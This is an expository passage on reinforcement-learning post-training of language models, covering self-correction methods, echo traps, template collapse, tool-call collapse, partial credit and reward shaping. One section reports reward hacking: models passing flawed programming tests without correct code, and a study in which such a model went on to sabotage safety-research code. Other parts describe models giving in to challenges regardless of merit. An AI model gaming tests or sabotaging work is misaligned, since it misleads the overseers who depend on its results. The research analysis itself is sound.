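A model trained with MaxRL can still settle on one strategy for each problem, because MaxRL gives all the successes in a group the same advantage. It was one of the three methods that reduced variety on ModeBench. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore added a memory to it. Their method, Re:Max, stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and trains on all of them equally often, including those the model now rarely gives. The memory can hold only solutions the model has already found. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Re:Max raised pass@8 by a relative 90 per cent over a variant of GRPO and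 nearly doubled the effective number of solutions.

### Tests on problems the base model never solved

Most of these experiments used problems the models could already solve some of the time. Qu and colleagues tested entropy bonuses, looser clipping and pass@k objectives on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They measured progress by the share of problems with at least one success in eight rollouts.

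The bonus and the looser clipping raised entropy sharply without making appreciably more problems solvable. The run with the bonus also had a KL penalty, but entropy still grew out of control early in training and the model never recovered. Qu and colleagues offer an explanation for the similar effect of looser clipping. A rare success contains many tokens to which the model assigns low probability. One update is too small to teach the model the whole solution, but it does lower the probability of the model's usual tokens. After many such updates, the model produces nearly random text, which is even less likely to contain a correct proof or calculation.

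The pass@k objectives did worse than the ordinary one. As $k$ increased, the model solved fewer problems and its average reward fell. The gradient estimator may partly explain this, since *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that estimators of this type can make advantages too large. Even with a better estimator, the same obstacle would remain when every attempt fails.

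That obstacle applies to any objective that depends only on the success rate. If the objective is $f(p)$, its gradient is $f'(p)\,\nabla p$, so the choice of $f$ changes only the weight $f'(p)$. For the logarithm, this weight offsets the tiny gradient described earlier. But the gradient has to be estimated from rollouts, and the estimate for the logarithm is an average over the successful ones, so it requires at least one success. MaxRL therefore gives much more weight to a first success but does not make it happen sooner.

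Ordinary training still made some progress on this set. With twice as many tokens allowed as in training, the base model solved 7.4 per cent of the problems within 16 attempts, and the trained model solved 32.9 per cent. The base model could therefore already solve some of these problems, though rarely. Adding hints from human solutions, which a later section covers, raised the share solved to 42.5 per cent.

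Objectives that emphasise rare successes are therefore most useful for problems that the model solves occasionally, perhaps once in ten or once in a hundred attempts. They can also help indirectly with problems it has never solved. In the Qwen3 experiments, MaxRL produced at least one correct rollout for a larger share of training prompts than GRPO did, and the gap persisted as training continued. The model may have learned to solve some of those prompts by training on other prompts.

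## Degenerate behaviours that language models have learned from reward

A language model can settle into a poor habit during training for several reasons, which the reward can help distinguish. At a deceptive local optimum, the habit keeps earning a middling reward, although a better behaviour would earn more under the same scoring procedure. If the reward rises and then falls, the model has lost a better behaviour it had already learned, which suggests unstable updates. If the habit already earns the maximum reward, the scoring procedure is flawed.

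### Second answers that repeat the first

In self-correction training, a model answers a question, looks for mistakes and answers again, without being told whether its first answer was right. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried rewarding a correct second answer. Both answers became more accurate, but the second was no more accurate than the first, because the model quickly learned to leave most of its answers unchanged.

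The model's starting accuracy shows why repetition paid. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6 per cent of competition mathematics problems right at its first attempt and 41.4 per cent at its second. It spoiled 30 per cent of its right answers and repaired only 10 per cent of its wrong ones, so simply repeating itself would have raised its second score by 11 points. In general, if the first answer is right with probability $a$, and revision spoils a share $l$ of right answers and repairs a share $f$ of wrong ones, the accuracy of the second answer is

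$$a+(1-a)f-a\,l$$

Revising an answer beats repeating it only if $(1-a)f>a\,l$, where $a$ is the share of first answers that are right, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $l$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. Gemini would have had to repair a third of its wrong answers to break even. The requirement gets stricter as first answers improve. If revision spoils 2 per cent of right answers, a model needs to repair more than 2 per cent of its wrong answers when it is right half the time, and more than 18 per cent when it is right 90 per cent of the time.

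At the start of training, repeating the first answer therefore fits the definition of a deceptive local optimum, because it earns more reward than the revisions the model is likely to make but less than careful revision would. Kumar and colleagues explain its persistence differently. A large model can learn to answer the training problems correctly at the first attempt, and repeating the answer then earns as much reward as an ability to correct mistakes would. The lack of that ability shows only on new problems. Both explanations could be right, at different stages of training.

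Supervised fine-tuning can produce the same habit. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini on pairs of answers, including some pairs in which both were right, it scored 55.0 per cent on both attempts, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Their remedy, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to the base model's. Once the model has stopped spoiling right answers, it can raise its score further only by repairing wrong ones. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also gets a bonus of $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. Results on 500 test problems show that both parts helped:

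| Training | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| SCoRe without its first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Training on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

The model solved 15 fewer problems on its second attempt when the first stage was removed, and nine fewer when the bonus was removed. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, SCoRe raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's second-attempt score from 56.7 to 64.6 per cent, while its first-attempt score stayed about the same.

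A bonus for improvement can itself encourage bad behaviour. If the reward is the difference between the two scores and training applies it to both answers, the model gains by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, proposed a compromise that works out as $r_2-0.5\,r_1$. The table compares the rewards for each combination of answers:

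| Reward | Right, then right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in scores | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| SCoRe's second answer, with $\alpha=2$ | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

The compromise still rewards a wrong answer followed by a right one twice as much as two right answers. SCoRe has the largest gap between these rewards, but Cho and colleagues note that it computes the reward for each answer separately, so a wrong first answer gains nothing from the bonus.

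Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, also found repetition when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write code that reproduces a chart. After supervised fine-tuning on single answers, more than 80 per cent of the model's second versions repeated the first. They fine-tuned it again on successful revisions, then began reinforcement learning by sampling eight revisions of the same first version. Because all eight share a starting point, a revision gets a positive advantage only if it scores above their average. A later stage trained the model on both versions together and scored only the final chart.

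SCoRe's first stage failed on Qwen2.5-1.5B because optimisation was unstable. Cho and colleagues found that when this model's second answer was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for Gemini, so holding the first answer in place also held the second. The KL penalty grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. A copy of the model that had first learned to write different second answers did not collapse, which suggests that SCoRe needs a base model that already revises its work.

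*PAG* (2025) instead has the model judge its first answer and write a second only if it finds the first one wrong. The share of answers that the model changed fell sharply under ordinary two-answer training, fell less under SCoRe, and stayed much higher under this selective revision.

A model can learn to revise its answers on request without learning when to keep them. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, November 2026) presented models with an opposing answer and an argument for it. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B kept the right answer 53 per cent of the time and Gemma-2 9B 25 per cent. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 84 per cent of the time and Gemma-2 9B 93 per cent. The models were mostly giving in whatever the argument. Retraining them with SCoRe improved their first answers, but they still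 gave up correct ones at close to the original rate.

This habit came from the base models, so it is not a local optimum that training found. Ordinary training for accuracy does not score how the model responds to a challenge. In Abbasloo and Cheng's alternative, the model argues against its own answer, judges the argument and answers again. The penalty is the same for giving up a right answer as for rejecting a right challenge, since penalising only the first would encourage the model never to change its mind. Models trained this way gave up correct answers less often than conventionally trained ones, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma.

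### Models that stop choosing whether to reason

Some models can either answer directly or reason at length first. Ideally, a model would reason only when a question needs it, but training can make it use the same mode for every question. Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) studied this in *Thinkless*, where the model begins each answer with a marker that selects the mode, and a correct direct answer receives slightly more reward than a correct long one.

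They traced the problem to how GRPO weights tokens. In its original form, GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer, so the marker's weight is one divided by the answer's length. The marker counts about 50 times as much on a 100-token answer as on a 5,000-token answer. The scores of the short, direct answers therefore largely determine which mode the model comes to prefer, and a few lucky or unlucky groups early in training can have a large effect. The fault is in the update, since the reward itself favours using both modes.

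*Thinkless* therefore gives the marker its own term in the objective, with a weight that does not depend on the answer's length. The trained model used long reasoning 50 to 90 per cent less often on several mathematics benchmarks, but did not stop using it.

*AdaCoT* (2025), from ByteDance, addresses a different cause. If one stage of training consists mainly of mathematics, long reasoning nearly always helps, and the model may learn to use it for every question. The reward is not deceptive, because this is the best policy for those prompts, but the prompts do not represent the questions users ask. During such stages, *AdaCoT* excludes from the update the token that determines whether the model reasons at length. The finished model reasoned at length on as few as 3.18 per cent of a sample of real user queries. Such a low rate can be appropriate if most queries are easy, so a model has lost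 the ability to choose only if its choice no longer depends on the question.

### The "echo trap" in agents

Agents that act over several turns can also fall into repetition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small Qwen2.5 models in four environments:

- In Bandit, the agent chooses between two arms, "Phoenix" and "Dragon". Phoenix always pays 0.15, and Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise.
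- In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them back, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle impossible.
- In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. It earns 1 if it reaches the goal without falling into a hole.
- In WebShop, the agent searches for and buys a product that matches a request.

In Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed, whether trained with PPO or GRPO. In Frozen Lake, training collapsed with PPO but was more stable with GRPO. When a run collapsed, the agent's reasoning typically became repetitive, the rewards within each group became more alike, and then the size of the gradient spiked. Wang and colleagues called this pattern the *echo trap*, because the model keeps reinforcing phrases it has already produced.

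In the published examples from Bandit, the model learned to choose the better arm, Dragon, but its reasoning degenerated. Before training, the reasoning compared what the names Dragon and Phoenix might suggest about the arms' rewards. After 150 steps, it only stated, in nearly identical words, that the model intended to pick Dragon. The model settled on Dragon even though Bandit seems prone to deceptive local optima. Dragon's average reward of 0.25 is higher than Phoenix's, but Dragon loses on three pulls out of four. If a group contains eight pulls of each arm, Phoenix has the higher average 37 per cent of the time, so many individual updates favour the worse arm.

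In Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards under PPO fell sharply at about step 40, while performance was close to its best. The average reward collapsed at about step 90, when the gradient also spiked. This looks like unstable optimisation, because a policy at a local optimum would have kept its reward. The narrower spread of rewards gave an early warning of the collapse, but the experiment does not show that it was the cause.

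In Sokoban, supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions from a search program reached a success rate of 74.6 per cent, compared with 20.3 per cent for the best reinforcement learning method. The model could therefore represent a much better policy than the one it learned by trial and error. In Frozen Lake, the two methods were almost equal, at 23 and 21.8 per cent respectively.

That reinforcement learning method, StarPO-S, already included several fixes. It trained only on the prompts whose rewards varied most, removed the KL penalty and loosened the upper clipping limit. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the most variable 75 per cent of prompts delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping only 50 per cent prevented it throughout the run. The benefit was smaller with GRPO.

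The agents also reasoned less as training went on, with the average length of their reasoning falling over 200 steps from 66 tokens to 18 in Bandit and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. The loss was not always harmful. In Sokoban, models trained without reasoning did about as well as those trained with it, and better when the puzzle used unfamiliar symbols. In Bandit, though, models trained without reasoning scored 81 per cent on a new pair of arms, compared with 100 per cent for those trained with it.

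Rewards based only on the outcome do not directly encourage sound reasoning. In one Sokoban rollout, the model planned to push the target instead of the box, later misjudged where the box was, and still solved the puzzle. Training on such a rollout reinforces the confused reasoning along with the moves that worked.

### Reasoning that stops depending on the question

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a form of degeneration that is harder to notice. The model keeps producing varied reasoning but produces much the same range of text for every question. They call this *template collapse*. If $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

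$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

$H(Z\mid X)$ is the entropy of the reasoning for a given prompt, which developers usually monitor. $I(X;Z)$ is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the prompt.

Monitoring entropy alone cannot distinguish a model that ignores its prompts from one that responds to them. Suppose a model sees eight prompts and answers each with one of the same eight stock paragraphs, chosen at random. The entropy for each prompt is $\log 8$, or about 2.08, and the mutual information between prompt and output is zero. If each prompt had its own set of eight paragraphs, the entropy for each prompt would still be 2.08, but the mutual information would rise to 2.08.

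Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for long texts, so the researchers estimate it from the rollouts in a training batch:

1. Take the reasoning from one rollout.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds that text after its own prompt, and after every other prompt in the batch.
3. Check whether its own prompt gives the highest probability, and repeat for the other rollouts.

If the reasoning no longer depends on the prompt, the right prompt gives the text the highest probability no more often than chance (1.6 per cent of the time with 64 prompts). Another version of the measure takes the text's log-probability per token under the right prompt and subtracts the average across all the prompts. The difference falls towards zero as the reasoning becomes generic.

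In training runs on seven kinds of task, including Sokoban, mathematics, web shopping and programming, the mutual information fell before performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual information measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Mutual information is therefore the better warning sign, although its correlation with success is modest.

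The researchers trace template collapse to prompts with little variation in reward. On such prompts the gradient from the reward is weak, as in the bound that Razin and colleagues proved, but the KL penalty and the entropy bonus stay at full strength. These two terms then dominate the update and, they argue, gradually make the model's reasoning less specific to each prompt. The explanation is less convincing for the KL penalty, which pulls the model towards what the base model would write for the same prompt and so need not make the reasoning generic.

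A more direct test divided the Sokoban prompts at each step into four groups by the variance of their rewards, and trained a separate three-billion-parameter model on each group:

| Prompts used for training | Success rate | Mutual information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second highest | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third highest | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
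| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The model trained on the prompts with the lowest reward variance had nearly the worst results, and its reasoning depended least on the input, yet its entropy was the second highest. Reward variance evidently matters, but this test does not show whether the penalties harmed the model or it had little to learn from.

The proposed fix ranks prompts by the variance of their rewards and trains only on the top ones that together account for 90 per cent of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, it keeps the first three. With PPO and a three-billion-parameter model, this filter raised the best success rate from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent in Sokoban and from 67.0 to 77.9 per cent in Frozen Lake. Scores on two mathematics tasks were already above 90 per cent and hardly changed. Another such comparison in Sokoban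 gave a smaller gain, from 15.6 to 23.6 per cent, so the benefit varies between runs.

Filtering by variance fails when variance poorly predicts how much a model can learn from a prompt. The benefit of filtering shrank as the researchers made Frozen Lake more random, and it disappeared once chance decided most outcomes. Filtering can also hurt when all the prompts have similar variances, because it throws away useful data. In one Frozen Lake setting with GRPO, filtering lowered success by five points.

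One result weakens the evidence linking mutual information to performance. In a Sokoban experiment, the researchers kept every prompt but trained only on each prompt's highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts. Success rose from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent, while the mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Reasoning can evidently become more generic while the agent's actions improve.

Template collapse seems more likely to come from a reward signal too weak to keep the model's reasoning dependent on the question than from a deceptive local optimum. The filtered runs show that better policies existed, but nothing suggests that the reward favoured generic reasoning over reasoning about the question.

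### Tool calls that turn into empty markers

Models that use software tools write special markers at the start and end of each tool call and at the end of their turn. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (June 2026), Hao, Jin and colleagues described training runs in which these markers came to dominate the models' output. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark of conversations that require several tool calls. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if the model handled the whole conversation correctly and 0 otherwise.

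Qwen2.5 initially kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate, but then stray markers began to appear in its replies. Eventually most of its outputs were just the marker that opens a tool call followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn. Its success rate fell from 3.5 per cent to zero.

An empty tool call earns nothing, so the collapse was not a local optimum. Hao and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning amplifying the markers too strongly. Every tool call contains these markers, so an update on one task can change how the model uses them on all the others. Once every rollout fails, the reward can no longer correct the model. Only the KL penalty could, and it was very weak in these runs.

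The collapsed model seems to have kept most of its underlying skill. On a different benchmark that used the same format for tool calls, it scored zero, compared with 31.6 per cent before training. With an unfamiliar format, it scored 24.75 per cent, close to its original 26.0. This shows only that the model could still handle simple requests, because it scored zero on multi-turn tasks in the unfamiliar format both before and after training.

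The researchers tried several ways of adding worked examples or advice to the training. The table shows average success on the original benchmark at the end of each run:

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 16.75% | 20.0% |
| GRPO only | 0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.25% | 0% |
| GRPO with one correct solution in each group | 1.5% | 0% |
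| GRPO with hints for some rollouts | 0% | 0.75% |
| GRPO alternating with supervised training on failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.25% |
| The same, with written analyses of the model's attempts | 25.75% | 19.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone improved both models. Among the methods that used reinforcement learning, only those that alternated it with supervised training improved both. Correct solutions and hints did not help when added directly to the reinforcement learning update. The researchers suggest that training on text the model would not have written itself changed its probabilities too abruptly.

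Qwen3's collapse after supervised fine-tuning probably had a simpler cause. The reinforcement learning prompts contained an empty reasoning section, but the supervised examples did not, so the format changed between the two stages of training.

The successful methods made performance worse with the unfamiliar format, where the two models trained by alternation scored 8.75 and 12.0 per cent, compared with 26.0 per cent for the untrained model. The supervised phases kept the tool calls well formed but made the model more dependent on one way of writing them.

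Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) described a related problem in *SimpleTIR*, which trains models to run code while solving mathematics problems. The models sometimes produce *void turns*, which contain neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Tool output can look very different from the model's own text, and may lead the model to start generating very unlikely tokens, which become part of the text it continues from. These tokens can produce extremely large gradients and destabilise training.

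The fix removes every rollout that contains a void turn before the update. Starting from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the trained system scored 50.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 22.1 for a model that reasoned only in text. Much of that difference may come from being able to run code, so it does not measure the filter's effect alone. The diagnosis is again unstable optimisation, since a void turn contributes nothing to the answer.

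### Exploits found before honest solutions

On a hard programming task, a model can earn its first reward by exploiting a flaw in the tests. Suppose it writes a working program once in 10,000 attempts and exploits the flaw once in 500. The first rewarded attempt then has a 95 per cent chance of being an exploit. GRPO reinforces the exploit as strongly as it would a working program.

Once the exploit is common, the model has little chance of learning the honest solution. If seven rollouts in a group use the exploit and the eighth contains a working program, all eight score 1 and every advantage is zero. More rollouts or a better update rule cannot help, because both answers get the same score. This is therefore reward hacking rather than a deceptive local optimum, even though the model found the exploit first because honest solutions were rare.

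In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic studied the consequences of reward hacking. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments from the company's own training that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in other settings, for example by trying to sabotage code meant for safety research.

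The documents increased the model's coverage of the exploits, so the experiment shows what can happen once a model can find an exploit. It does not measure how often models find one without help. One remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. This greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, but the model kept exploiting the tests.

A rising reward does not reveal this problem. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a reward combines several measures and the model exploits some of them, Verma recommends making the reward depend on whether the answer is correct. This works only if the correctness check is reliable, and on programming tasks the check is often the same test that the model has learned to pass without writing correct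 code.

Correcting the tests removes the exploit's reward but does not make a genuine solution more likely. A model that uses the exploit in almost every attempt will now fail almost every time, so the reward is sparse again. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the exploit became common avoids this, but the model will still need some other way to find its first genuine solution.

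## Partial credit: when it starts learning and when it blocks it

*Partial credit*, which is reward for an answer that meets only part of the goal, can help a model towards its first genuine solution. A program that passes six of ten tests might earn 0.6 instead of 0. If another attempt in the same group passes three tests, the two have different advantages, and the model can learn from the group even though no program passed every test.

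The same change also creates the risk. If programs that pass six tests are common and fully working ones are rare, partial credit makes the six-test program the kind of mediocre answer that, by Shang and colleagues' theorem, can stall training for a very long time. Under an all-or-nothing reward, that program earns no more than the worst one, so the reward doesn't push the model toward it.

Partial credit can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model writes a fully working program 30 per cent of the time and otherwise passes no tests, while another always passes 60 per cent of the tests. The first averages 0.3 under either reward. The second scores 0 under the all-or-nothing reward but 0.6 with partial credit.

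### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

*Reward shaping* means adding extra rewards to guide learning, and it can easily go wrong. Verma warns that an agent paid for each form field it fills may keep filling fields and never submit the form. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising each state is, and pays the agent for changes in it:

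$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

With no discounting ($\gamma=1$), an agent gains some reward for filling a field and loses the same amount for clearing it, so repeatedly filling and clearing the field earns nothing.

Over a whole rollout of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

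If the potential is zero when the rollout ends, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. For example, potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and finally 0 give extra rewards of 0.3, 0.4 and −0.9, which total −0.2. This total depends only on the starting state, which for a language model is the prompt. Every policy's average score for that prompt therefore shifts by the same amount, so the extra rewards don't change which policy is best.

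Rewarding a program for the share of tests it passes lets a half-working program keep its credit at the end, so it is not this kind of shaping. Taking that credit back would restore the guarantee, but it would also remove the difference in reward between a program that passes six tests and one that passes three.

The guarantee doesn't cover learning speed. If GRPO adds all the rewards in a rollout into one score, shaping changes every score in the group by the same amount. GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which removes the change, so the update is the same as it would be without shaping.

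Without discounting, the shaped rewards that follow step $t$ add up to $R-\Phi(s_t)$, where $R$ is the final score. If a method credits each step with only these rewards, the potential acts as a baseline, because $\Phi(s_t)$ does not depend on the decision made at that step. A baseline can reduce noise but leaves the average gradient unchanged, so if the correct answer has a probability of one in a million, the gradient is as tiny as it would be without shaping. Potential-based shaping therefore helps more with delayed rewards than with sparse ones. It can have a larger effect in methods that look only a few steps ahead, where the potential serves as an estimate of what will happen later.

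Shang and colleagues point out that checking whether a reward preserves the ranking of policies is a poor way to judge it for policy gradient training, because a reward that preserves the ranking can still slow learning, and one that changes it can speed learning up.

### A puzzle that the base model never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* gives a clear example of partial credit working where nothing else had. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the game. Its programs can remove a colour from the front of the tape and branch on it, or add a colour to the end. They also wrote new puzzles, so models could not have seen the language or the puzzles in pretraining.

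In the family of puzzles called HAS, a program must accept tapes that contain a particular pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. The researchers trained it on 742 puzzles, with 48 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, and compared three rewards:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
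| Share of tests passed | Rose at first, then levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test |
| Share of tests passed, then 1 or 0 | Full passes stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose to nearly 100 per cent |

The model trained in two stages solved all 100 test puzzles. These had different patterns from the training puzzles, so the model had learned a general method for the family. The researchers call the sudden rise after a long plateau *grokking*, a term from earlier work on small networks that memorise their training data and only much later learn to generalise.

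The plateau contained more successes than its graph suggests. Each step used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.5 per cent would produce about four fully working programs per step. The base model's rate was far lower. If it failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below 0.02 per cent, or at most about one success every six or seven steps.

Why did the switch matter, when a fully working program earned the top score under both rewards? Consider a group of 16 with one working program, eight that pass 70 per cent of the tests and seven that pass 50 per cent. GRPO gives these advantages:

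| Program | Share of tests passed | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The one working program | 2.72 | 3.87 |
| Each of eight passing 70 per cent | 0.51 | −0.26 |
| Each of seven passing 50 per cent | −0.97 | −0.26 |

With partial credit, the eight mediocre programs together receive more positive weight than the working one. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, 92 per cent of groups contain no working program. In those groups, partial credit keeps pushing the model towards programs that pass 70 per cent of the tests, while the all-or-nothing reward produces no update. Mediocre programs may be easy to find in HAS, because a program that rejects every tape would pass every test in which the tape lacks the pattern.

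The plateau under partial credit looks like a deceptive local optimum, because the later success shows that the model could represent a much better policy and that training could reach it from the same warm-up.

The researchers also tried to shorten the plateau. When a puzzle came up again, they added its most recent successful solutions, up to three, to the group. The sudden rise came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach full accuracy, probably because the old solutions came from outdated versions of the policy. Showing the model its failed test cases and letting it continue also made the rise come earlier, but training became less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution even after seeing the feedback.

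Training on related puzzles could replace the partial credit, but how much those puzzles had in common with HAS evidently mattered more than how hard they were. After some basic puzzles, the researchers trained the model on one of two families of similar difficulty. When the puzzles involved matching patterns of colours, the model went on to master HAS almost completely. When they involved treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers, its success on HAS stayed low.

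Partial credit did not lead to full passes in every puzzle family. On the harder PREPEND puzzles, the share of tests passed rose modestly and then levelled off, but full passes stayed at zero.

Partial credit was not always necessary. DELTA also includes programs that simulate bouncing balls. The base model could already write some of the simplest ones, so the researchers used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70 per cent at around step 200. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that a brief warm-up with partial credit makes learning faster and smoother when the starting success rate is low but above zero.

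### Half credit for one of two instructions

In experiments by Shang and colleagues, partial credit had the opposite effect. They added the same two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. A program could check both. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 96 rollouts per prompt, and compared two rewards, one that gave 0.5 for each instruction followed and another that gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

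When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for following just one could teach it only the easier instruction. The all-or-nothing reward, which gave no credit for following just one, could teach it both. When the model started out about equally likely to follow each instruction, both rewards usually worked. The researchers found the same pattern with a Llama model and an OLMo model.

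A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model follows the easier instruction 60 per cent of the time and the harder one 2 per cent of the time, independently. There are then four kinds of response. If each has its own logit, as in the earlier worked example, their probabilities start to change at these relative rates per unit of training time:

| Instructions followed | Starting probability | Half credit for each | All or nothing |
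|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.2% | −1.0% | +1.8% |
| Easier only | 58.8% | +9.4% | −0.1% |
| Harder only | 0.8% | −1.7% | +0.6% |
| Neither | 39.2% | −14.0% | +0.1% |

Responses that follow both instructions earn the most, but with half credit they become rarer at first. With the all-or-nothing reward, they become more common from the start.

The result changes if the model can learn each instruction separately, with one parameter controlling how often it follows the easier instruction and another controlling how often it follows the harder one. The chance of following the harder instruction then rises by about 1 per cent per unit of time under either reward, so half credit does not block learning. A real model probably falls between these two cases.

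That may help explain the counterexamples Shang and colleagues found. With some pairs of instructions, the model initially followed one far more often than the other, yet it quickly learned both with half credit. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes taught both instructions in these pairs too, and sometimes neither. It often failed when the model almost never followed both at the start. Initial probabilities alone therefore do not predict which reward will work better.

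Even in the experiment that favoured the all-or-nothing reward, models trained with it learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Results varied between runs with the same random seed, because GPU computation is not perfectly repeatable. When the model rarely follows both instructions, a few lucky samples early on can decide whether it learns to. Developers may therefore have to choose between partial credit, where the model may learn only half the task, and an all-or-nothing reward, where it sometimes learns nothing.

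### Rewarding progress within an answer

Partial credit can also reward the steps of an answer instead of its final quality. A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step. Human ratings of every step are expensive, so researchers have trained such models to predict how likely a solution is to succeed from a given point. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) noted that automated scores of this kind had improved reinforcement learning by only 1 to 2 per cent over rewards for the final answer.

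Researchers trained Gemma models on competition mathematics and estimated the value of each step with a separate model, called the *prover*. The value $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the chance that the prover $\mu$ will reach the right answer after step $a$ in state $s$. When they used a strong prover and added this value to the ordinary reward, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". It then restated the question and often got the answer wrong. Asked to evaluate $x^2+y^2-z^2+2xy$ with $x=-3$, $y=5$ and $z=-4$, it restated the problem, said it would plug in the values, and answered −2 instead of −12.

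A strong prover that solves a problem 90 per cent of the time will still solve it about 90 per cent of the time after a step that only restates the question, so this empty step earns about 0.9. Correct answers would have earned more, but in several runs the model did not return to producing them, which fits the definition of a deceptive local optimum.

The remedy is to reward the change in the prover's chance of success:

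$$A^\mu(s_h,a_h)=Q^\mu(s_h,a_h)-Q^\mu(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

A restatement now earns about zero. A step that raises the prover's chance of success from 30 to 70 per cent earns 0.4, and a mistake that lowers it from 70 to 20 per cent earns -0.5.

With exact gradients over every possible step, the two rewards would produce the same update. They differ only by the earlier value, which is the same for every next step from a given state and so acts as a baseline. Real training samples only a few steps, so a reward that is almost always positive reinforces whichever steps happen to be sampled. Subtracting the earlier value removes that effect.

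This progress reward resembles potential-based shaping, with the prover's chance of success as the potential. But Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress, not that of later steps, so the terms do not cancel and the 1999 guarantee does not apply. The method can therefore change the direction of training, whereas potential-based shaping would only reduce noise.

Much depends on the prover. If it is the same as the model being trained, its progress scores add nothing to the average update except a larger step size. A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere, and a very weak one almost never succeeds, so in both cases most steps earn about zero. For an idealised update with step size $\eta$, Setlur and colleagues proved that the improvement in the model's average success is at least of the order of

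$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

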